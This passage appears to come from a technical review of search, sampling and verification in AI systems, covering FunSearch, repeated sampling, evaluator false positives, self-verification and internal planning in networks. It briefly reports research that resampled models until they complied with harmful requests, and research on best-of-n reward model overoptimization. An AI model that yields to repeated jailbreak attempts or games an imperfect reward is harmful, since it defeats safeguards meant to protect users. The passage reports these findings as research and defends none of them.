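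To make the code clearer, the researchers then ran FunSearch again with a small penalty for each high-priority vector that the greedy procedure had to reject. They noticed that the function treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within a group left the priority unchanged. They found the same symmetry in the set itself. Fewer than 1% of full-size sets of this kind are symmetric, yet all three successful runs had found a symmetric one, probably because regular objects are easier to describe with short programs than irregular ones.

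This suggested looking only for symmetric sets, so the researchers rewrote the skeleton. Each group of three entries now had 7 allowed patterns, up to rotation, instead of 27. In 24 dimensions, this reduced the number of vectors to consider from 3^24, about 282 billion, to 7^8, about 5.8 million. Searches in this smaller space produced a set of 237,984 vectors and a bound of 2.2202. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also attributes the rapid progress that followed to the smaller space.

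FunSearch therefore raised the bound by 0.0004 before anyone read the code it generated and by another 0.0018 afterwards. About four-fifths of the improvement depended on people noticing the symmetry and changing the search, though they noticed it in a program the loop had found.

*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a related system to raise FunSearch's record to 2.2203. By November 2026, *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) had proved a bound above 2.2292, using a new kind of construction whose building blocks may themselves contain lines. Its improvement on FunSearch's bound is about four times as large as FunSearch's improvement on the previous record.

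### Packing bins

The researchers also applied FunSearch to a practical problem called online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. A common rule called best fit puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. The researchers started from best fit and evolved a function that scores the available bins.

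The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, which an online rule generally can't reach.

| Test set | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| OR1, the smallest standard set | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4, the largest standard set | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 5,000 items resembling real schedules | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 100,000 items resembling real schedules | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch evolved the rule for the standard sets using only problems of OR1's size, but the rule's lead was greater on larger problems. On the schedule-like data, FunSearch beat best fit in all ten runs, so it succeeded far more reliably here than on the eight-dimensional cap set.

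The best rule for the standard sets is short enough to follow by hand. It scores each bin by the gap that would be left after adding the item. A gap of 2 or less scores 4, and the score falls as the gap grows, to 0.9 for a gap of 8. It then rises again, reaching 0.99 for gaps above 21. The rule therefore chooses a gap of 30 over a gap of 8, whereas best fit chooses the gap of 8, which will probably be wasted because few items are that small.

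### What each part contributed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed or replaced the parts one at a time to see which mattered. They ran each version five times to try to find a full-size symmetric admissible set of 3,003 vectors in 15 dimensions.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
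| No evolution: every sample comes from the original prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton: the model writes code to list all vectors in order | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutations instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to tell 2 successes from 1. The average set size is more informative, and it fell most without the skeleton or without evolution. The version without evolution just samples and filters, using the same model and about as many samples, so feedback clearly helped on this problem. Other researchers revisited this comparison starting in late 2025.

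Random mutation did surprisingly well. After more than 50 million programs, its best run was still at least 240 vectors short of the full set, but that could still be about 92% of the maximum. The researchers had also tuned the mutations by hand to try to ensure they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. They took the result as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolutionary loop contribute on their own. The language model made up most of the remaining difference and saved people from designing mutations for each problem. StarCoder also missed the full set, but its sets were large enough to beat the capacity bound from before FunSearch.

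The skeleton helps partly because the greedy procedure builds a legal cap set whatever priorities the function returns. The size of that set shows whether the function is slightly better or worse than the last one. A model that wrote out the vectors directly would mostly produce illegal sets, which a simple evaluator would score as zero. The skeleton therefore does much to meet the condition that intermediate steps earn a reward. It can also still produce the best answer, since a function that ranks the members of the largest cap set above all other vectors would reproduce that set. The skeleton's details matter in other problems too. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) describes FunSearch runs on a bin-packing task with different starting programs and stresses the importance of the starting structure.

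Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model, Codey, as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas" and doubt that it used much context about the problem. If they are right, Codey is close to being a component that does no planning, although FunSearch as a whole still searches explicitly. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses whether FunSearch was just another case of brute-force search. A million programs is a large sample but a negligible fraction of the 3^1,600 possibilities, and random edits did worse with far more programs.

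Human insight can also enter through the prompt. Zhai and colleagues matched the 512-element set with far fewer model calls. Their model writes programs with adjustable parts, and ordinary code then searches through the settings. Their prompt also told the model to consider how the entry in position i relates to the one in position −i, counting from the end, which is a relationship FunSearch's record-setting function had used. They report that hints of this kind helped greatly, so the reduction in model calls isn't due to the new search method alone.

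FunSearch worked best on problems with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a skeleton with one part left to evolve. In 2023 its developers gave theorem proving as an example of a poor fit, because it was unclear how to score a partly correct proof. FunSearch's 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, applied evolutionary search more widely. Peng and colleagues note that its applications included the software and hardware that run large computations.

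## 2024: how far more samples help, and how evaluator errors limit them

By 2024, freely available models were cheap enough for researchers to sample thousands of times per problem. Researchers used these models to measure how much repeated, independent sampling improves results and what limits the improvement.

### Ten thousand tries

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) generated up to 10,000 independent samples per problem with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. The problems came from two sets of mathematics questions (GSM8K and the harder MATH), a set of formal proofs, and the programming contests that DeepMind had collected for AlphaCode. In a fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had to resolve real GitHub issues by editing each project's code. It had up to 250 attempts per issue, each a whole session of browsing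 and editing files.

*Coverage* is the share of problems with at least one correct sample, or pass@k averaged over problems. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time resolved 43% with one attempt. Several attempts with a cheap model could also resolve more issues for less money than one attempt with an expensive model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue resolved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures count an issue as resolved if any attempt passes the project's tests, but a developer with a new bug may not have a test for it yet.

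Very weak models improved the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the contest problems, and the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Some of that 57% may be luck, since only the final answer counted. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but Llama 3, a much better model, wrote those solutions. On the contest problems, no Pythia model wrote a single correct program in 10,000 tries.

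For most tasks and models, coverage c after k samples roughly follows the curve

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are both negative, so c climbs towards 1. A curve of this form through the first and last SWE-bench results has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It gives 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% measured, and would give about 70% for 2,500. The formal proofs fit the curve worst.

A system may generate a correct answer and still fail to select it. On MATH, the smaller Llama 3 produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and for 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose one answer per problem by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't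 find a rare correct answer, because an answer that appears in 1% of samples loses to any wrong answer that appears in 2%.

Even the automatic tests had faults. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could give different results for the same code. On 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

### Why the average improves so slowly

If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. If p is 1%, a thousand samples leave a failure chance of about 0.004%. But the average over a benchmark improves far more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to a small number of very hard problems.

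Suppose a benchmark's problems have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k samples is then 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 samples, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The easy problems are solved early, leaving mostly problems with p below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(m−1), the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−m), and so is the failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this, and also that under mild conditions a power law can arise only in this way. Halving the failures takes twice as many samples if m = 1, four times as many if m = 0.5, and 32 times as many if m = 0.2.

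They checked the explanation on Pythia models answering 128 MATH problems and on repeated attempts to make several models comply with 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports the explanation. It complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard cases, and its failures fell faster than any power law.

This also allows better forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution of p from a limited number of samples instead of extending the average curve. They used the number of problems with no success so far to estimate the distribution's lower end. On simulated data, this cut the error in the exponent to about a tenth. The forecast is for the benchmark as a whole, so a user can't tell from it whether their own problem has a p of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

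### The ceiling set by false positives

Everything so far assumes that the program recognizes a correct answer when it has one. Suppose instead that it draws samples until the evaluator accepts one, and returns that one. Each sample is correct and accepted with probability p, wrong but accepted with probability f, and otherwise rejected. The first accepted sample may come on the first draw, the second or any later one, so the chance that it is correct is

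p × [1 + (1 − p − f) + (1 − p − f)² + ...] = p / (p + f)

If each draw has a probability p = 0.001 of being correct and f = 0.002 of being wrong but accepted, an accepted answer is right one time in three, however many draws the program makes. More draws only make it more likely that the program accepts an answer at all. After 1,000 draws, it has accepted an answer with probability 95% and a correct one with probability 32%. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 draws is correct (pass@1,000) is 63%.

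The evaluator in this example is very good by ordinary standards, since it accepts every correct answer and rejects 99.8% of wrong ones. But f would have to be p/9, or about one sample in 9,000, for accepted answers to be right 90% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to be especially strict when correct answers are rare, which is also when people most want to draw many samples.

Rejecting correct answers can also lower the ceiling. If the evaluator also rejected half of them, p in the formula would fall to 0.0005 and the ceiling to one in five. With a proof checker, f is zero, so wrongful rejections only increase the number of samples needed.

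The ceiling applies to a program that returns the first accepted answer. A program can partly avoid it by collecting many accepted answers and returning the most common one, much as AlphaCode did with its clusters. This can work even if f is larger than p, as long as the wrong answers are spread over many different mistakes.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how well the limit predicts real results. They used the same 12 models as generators and evaluators, and let each pair make up to ten attempts per problem. The share of accepted answers that were right, minus the generator's accuracy without an evaluator, predicted the improvement well, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

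### Weak models and incomplete tests

The ceiling matters most when people hope to replace a strong model with many samples from a cheap one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original unit tests as the evaluator for two collections of short programming problems, one of which was the 164 problems OpenAI wrote for Codex. It then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of tests for the same problems to find out which were correct.

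Weaker models had a higher share of false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For several models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-try accuracy, so they could not have caught up with GPT-4o by this method even with unlimited samples. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

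Most of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor, so better tests would remove much of it. People wrote the original tests, but a user with a new problem often has to rely on tests that a model wrote. Stroebl and colleagues noted that such tests could widen the gap between passing the tests and being correct, but they did not try model-written tests.

They also asked when to stop sampling if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program 1 point and no program 0, and deducted up to 8 points for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though making more attempts carried no penalty. At that level, returning an accepted program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Easy problems usually produce an accepted program within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from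 hard problems, where a larger share of accepted programs are wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

False positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers found no obvious reason for the difference.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Many evaluators give a score instead of a pass or fail, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest score. If each score is the candidate's true quality plus some random error, the winner tends to be a good candidate whose error also raised its score. This error tends to grow with the number of candidates, so the winning score overstates the winner's quality by more.

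Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The expected quality of a candidate is above average by only a fraction of its lead in score, and that fraction is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If true quality and evaluator error have equal variance, on average half of a candidate's lead in score reflects higher quality. With both variances at 1, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.2 and an average true quality of 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The overestimate doubles, but the chosen candidate is still better on average. In this simple case, adding candidates never lowers the expected quality of the one chosen.

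Quality falls with more samples only if something is wrong with the highest scores in particular. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is worthless but has a feature that earns it the top score. The system will select such a candidate 1% of the time with 10 samples, 63% of the time with 1,000, and nearly always with 10,000. Faults of this kind may explain why results with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier got worse beyond about 400 solutions per problem.

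Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall directly. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then chose the best of n answers according to a small model and looked up the large model's score for the same answer. The results followed

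R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here R is the improvement in the large model's score, and α and β depend on the small model. The expression under the root is the usual estimate of how far best-of-n moves the output distribution. R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak were at d = 2, for example, the best n would be about 150, and the gain would fall to zero at about 24 million. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

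Larger reward models with more training data gave better results. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the amount of data affects results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies this question. Because the experiment used a model in place of human judges throughout, it can't show where the peak would be with real people.

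#### When to stop widening a beam search

In beam search the program makes such a choice after every step. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studied a version that keeps k partial answers, generates k continuations of each, and keeps the best k of the resulting k² candidates.

Their analysis assumes that one candidate is correct and n − 1 are wrong. The correct one is better by Δ, and every score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the wrong candidates gains about σ × √(2 ln(n − 1)) from its error. This exceeds Δ once n is greater than

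1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

| Δ/σ | Largest useful number of candidates | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

A modest improvement in the evaluator therefore allows a much wider search. The experiments compared two evaluators on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it. The other was a process reward model, a network trained to judge individual steps of reasoning.

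| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The experiments clearly show that whether a wider search helps depends on the evaluator. It is less clear that the formula explains the two declines, because it assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the program generates. If the share of correct candidates instead stays the same as their number grows, and the evaluator's errors are normally distributed and of equal size, then adding candidates can't make a single round of selection worse, as in the simple case above. Perplexity probably has a more systematic fault, such as a preference for fluent but wrong steps. Dalal and colleagues looked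 at 25 questions that Mistral got right with width 1 and wrong with width 4, and the wrong answers consistently had better perplexity than the right ones. They tested no width above 4, so they did not find the width at which the process reward model stops helping.

### A model that checks its own answers

If a problem has no tests and no trained evaluator, the obvious substitute is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tried this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using 100 instances each of four problems. These were the Game of 24, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, planning moves in Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions.

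In the self-checking version, GPT-4 proposed an answer, criticized it in a separate call, and tried again with the criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, an ordinary program checked the answers, and its verdicts were always correct.

| Problem | One try | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks, says only right or wrong | Program checks, names the first error | Same prompt 15 times, program checks |
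|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking made three of the four results worse. On graph colouring, this was because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and the loop moved on to worse ones. GPT-4 judged Game of 24 answers more accurately, accepting 79% of correct ones and 10% of wrong ones. If 5% of answers were correct, the ceiling formula predicts that about 29% of those it accepted would be right. The loop got only 3% right overall, so either GPT-4 accepted a larger share of the wrong answers it produced in the loop, or its criticism made later attempts worse.

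The last column shows that repeating the same prompt, with no memory of earlier failures, did about as well as feedback on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. They give little weight to the exception, Blocksworld, where feedback naming the first error solved 87% of instances and repeating the prompt solved 68%.

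#### LLM-Modulo

The same research group turned this into a general design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). They argue that a language model should propose plans and external checkers should decide whether to accept them. *Hard critics* check correctness, such as whether each action is possible at that point in the plan. *Soft critics* judge style or preference, and can be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into the next prompt, and the loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan.

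Any plan the system returns then satisfies the hard critics, however bad the model is, but a bad model makes it less likely that the system returns a plan at all. With up to 15 rounds, the design solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set of delivery problems, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely proposed anything workable. On a travel-planning test where GPT-3.5 had succeeded 0.7% of the time, adding critics for budgets and similar constraints raised the success rate about sixfold, which still left most trips unplanned.

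The guarantee holds only if the critics are correct. A plan checker works from a written description of what each action requires and does, and if that description is wrong, an approved plan can fail. Kambhampati and colleagues want experts to write these descriptions once per subject, with a model's help. They also found that models could write many of the critics for travel planning, which saves work, but somebody then has to check those critics.

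They also argue that a network that spends a fixed amount of time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning, since some questions need far more time than others. This argument is weaker against models that write thousands of tokens before they answer. But the design doesn't depend on it, because a reliable checker is useful whether or not the model can plan.

### Do newer models check themselves better?

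An agent's approval of its own work is still weak evidence that the work is correct. The most direct measurement comes from Luo, Wei and colleagues (September 2026), who studied ten command-line agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*. They rebuilt the state in which each agent first had a complete solution, ran the official tests on it, and compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

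The agents checked their work more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they caught. Of the solutions that passed an agent's own checks, 52% were correct.

Even so, accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the last, whereas GPT-4's self-criticism had mostly lowered it. The comparison somewhat favors the newer models, because these agents could run their programs and look at the output. Part of the checking therefore came from outside the model, and Luo and colleagues did not measure how much.

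Checking by reading alone has also improved. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) averaged the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. This average ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if both shares are 87.7%, the ceiling formula shows that only 44% of accepted proofs are correct when one proof in ten is correct. Results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and one prompt lowered GPT-5.2's result by 27.3%.

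Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and found that having a model check answers helped least when the answers were its own and most when they came from an unrelated model. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. One likely reason is that newer models already do some checking as they write, which leaves fewer mistakes for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

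A model may accept its own mistakes because it is lenient with all answers, or because its mistakes are hard for any model to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) illustrates the second possibility. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own mathematics, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) controlled for both effects statistically, using questions about medical images. For all six models tested, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was the model's own.

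Training can reduce this weakness. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and their reasoning was much shorter. For someone building a loop today, an easier remedy is to use an evaluator from a different model family than the generator.

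### Gains measured in training compute

All these methods improve results without changing the model, but they are hard to compare because they are measured on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score using a technique, and a model without the technique would have to be trained with C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

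| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, relative to the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26, on mathematics | 200 times |
| LATS, the agent with Monte Carlo tree search | More than 10, on programming | About 80 times |
| AlphaCode's methods for choosing samples | About 6, on programming | Less than 2 times |
| Tree of Thoughts | Too little data | 100 times |

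AlphaCode needed little extra computation, presumably because the system it was compared with already drew thousands of samples. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They often estimated a gain by finding a larger model that the improved one had beaten, so many of the figures are lower bounds, and they had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 26 applies only to the test in question, whereas training with 26 times the computation would have improved the model at many other things.

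The unit doesn't show who pays or when. Training is a single large expense for the developer, while a search adds to the cost of every answer. For a user with one valuable question, 200 times the price of an answer may be a small expense, and that user can write a sampling loop without the developer's permission. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because other people may later get more out of it than the developer's tests did. The right margin depends partly on the evaluators those people have. With a proof checker, they can keep sampling for as long as they can pay, but with a few incomplete tests they may never match the larger model.

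## 2024 to 2026: models that search within their own reasoning

In the scaffolds described so far, the model proposes or judges answers and ordinary code compares them. Whether the model also searches depends on whether one considers a single *forward pass*, which is one run of the network and yields one token, or a long answer, which takes thousands of passes. Researchers have found signs that models look ahead within single passes, and since 2024 developers have trained models that search openly in the text they write.

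### Preparing for later tokens

In each forward pass, the network computes lists of numbers called hidden states, which the passes for later tokens can use. Work done in one pass can therefore help with later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways this could happen. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something useless for the current token because it will be useful for a later one. With *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps most with the current token also happens to help with later ones.

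After a bad prediction, training normally changes the weights to improve the pass that made the prediction and to make earlier passes leave more useful hidden states. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the second kind of change, so each pass learned only to predict its own next token. If myopic models do much worse than ordinary ones, pre-caching (preparing information for later passes) must matter.

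The first experiment used a task that is very hard without pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers and must sometimes output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. An ordinary two-layer model learned to compute each sine as soon as it read the number, before the sine was needed. In one version of the task, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

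The difference was small on ordinary English. The prediction error of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier tokens scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The gap between normal and myopic training widened with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

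The best-known example of looking ahead comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, writes rhyming couplets. The researchers approximated the network with a more readable one made of *features*, units that each tend to respond to a single concept. In one poem the first line ended with "grab it", and the model finished the second with "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". They also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote 25 other poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

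Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. The experiments therefore show that the model sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) proposed a stricter test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. By their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word and a context that fits it. It isn't enough that researchers can predict later words from the hidden states, because they could do that with a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which needs no plan.

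The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" because the next word is "accountant". Among Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, those with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. In smaller models that had failed, making the features for that word five times as strong often produced the right article.

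Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But they were just as likely to reach it when completing the original second line, with its last word removed, as when completing the line they had written after the change. The models represented a rhyme in advance but hardly adjusted the rest of the line to lead to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that information about the coming rhyme is more concentrated at the line break in larger models, most clearly in Google's Gemma-3 family, from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

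### Looking ahead is not yet comparing

"Rabbit" and "habit" were both active as options and one prevailed, as happens with an image classifier's labels. For this to be explicit search, the network would also have to compute something about each option, such as where it leads, and choose on that basis. The best evidence on whether networks do this comes from those that play games, where researchers know what the options are.

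The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally runs a neural network inside Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single forward pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. If the player's current move is counted as the first, the opponent's reply is the second and the player's next move is the third.

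The network keeps separate hidden states for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the hidden states of one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its hidden states in one of the later layers lowered the odds of the right first move by enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For the most important of the 61 squares not directly involved, the drop would have been only to about 37%. A simple classifier could also identify the third move from the hidden states with 92% accuracy.

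Each of these puzzles has only one winning line, so the results are evidence that the network looks ahead, but not that it compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, therefore collected 609 puzzles with two good lines and an almost even split in the network's preference between them. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compares where the lines lead. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, but could not rule out that all this is sophisticated pattern matching.

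The network's developers trained it to predict how MCTS would divide its visits among the possible moves, so an outer search supplied the training data for whatever search goes on inside. However, the internal look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the move each layer would have chosen and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these ended in checkmate. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves. Weakening that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

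The same network also estimates who is winning. In 97% of the puzzles it failed, it rated the player's chances higher after the right move than after the move it chose. A scaffold that tried both moves and compared these estimates would have corrected nearly all the mistakes. So a network that already does some search internally can still gain a lot from a very small external search.

A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, comes closer to explicit search. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game's rules. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that it still plans routes for the boxes and replaces those that turn out to be blocked.

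In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. At an obstacle it produces negative values, which travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over. If two routes conflict, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. When the researchers wiped the stored routes at every step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the channels that did not hold routes.

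This looks like a search with several candidates and a kind of score, though nobody programmed it. The network is small and was trained on a single game, so it provides little evidence of how common such search is in language models, where the evidence so far is mostly of models planning words in advance. But it does mean that a developer can't assume a network does no search just because nobody programmed one.

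### Search written out as text

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a search inside it can be. A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them in later passes. Chain-of-thought prompting already used this method, but the models of 2023 seldom backtracked after a bad step. Later models learned to do so more often through reinforcement learning.

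Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Post-Training*, describe how it applies to text. The state s_t is everything written so far, the action a_t is the next token, and the reward G usually comes at the end. In the simplest method, the training program changes the model's weights θ by

θ ← θ + α × (G − b) × Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where π is the probability that the model gave each token, α sets the size of the change, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token in the right attempts, including any sentence in which the model doubts a result and starts again. Nobody has to label good or bad steps. If attempts with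 more checking succeed more often, checking becomes more common.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest public demonstration of a model learning to search within its own reasoning, with a model called R1-Zero. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek started from a model that had not been trained on worked examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for using a fixed format that separates the reasoning from the answer. During training, the model began to review its own steps and try other approaches. Its output also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added training on examples to make the final model, R1.

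This kind of training is a generate-and-test loop. The model generates answers, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones shape later attempts. Training stores the results in the network's weights rather than in a program database, so the model can use them on new problems.

In the Game of 24, a reasoning model can do the work of a scaffold within its own text. Asked to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, it might first write 10 − 9 = 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 13. It tries a few combinations, writes that none of them works and returns to the start. Then it writes 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and finds (10 − 4) × 4. The model has proposed two first steps, judged both and kept the better one, using the text as its memory. No code ensures that such a search covers every branch or that the model's arithmetic is right. But the model can learn something from a failed branch that a fixed search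 procedure would ignore, such as the need for a 6 to multiply by 4.

A written search might contribute nothing to the answer if the network had already determined it before the writing began. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested this by training a small add-on to predict the final answer from the hidden states at each point in the reasoning. On tasks that combine several operations, the predictions were close to random until the last one or two steps. On simple tasks, early hidden states could already contain a rough version of the answer. The writing therefore seems to help produce the answer on harder problems, which are also the ones people use reasoning models for.

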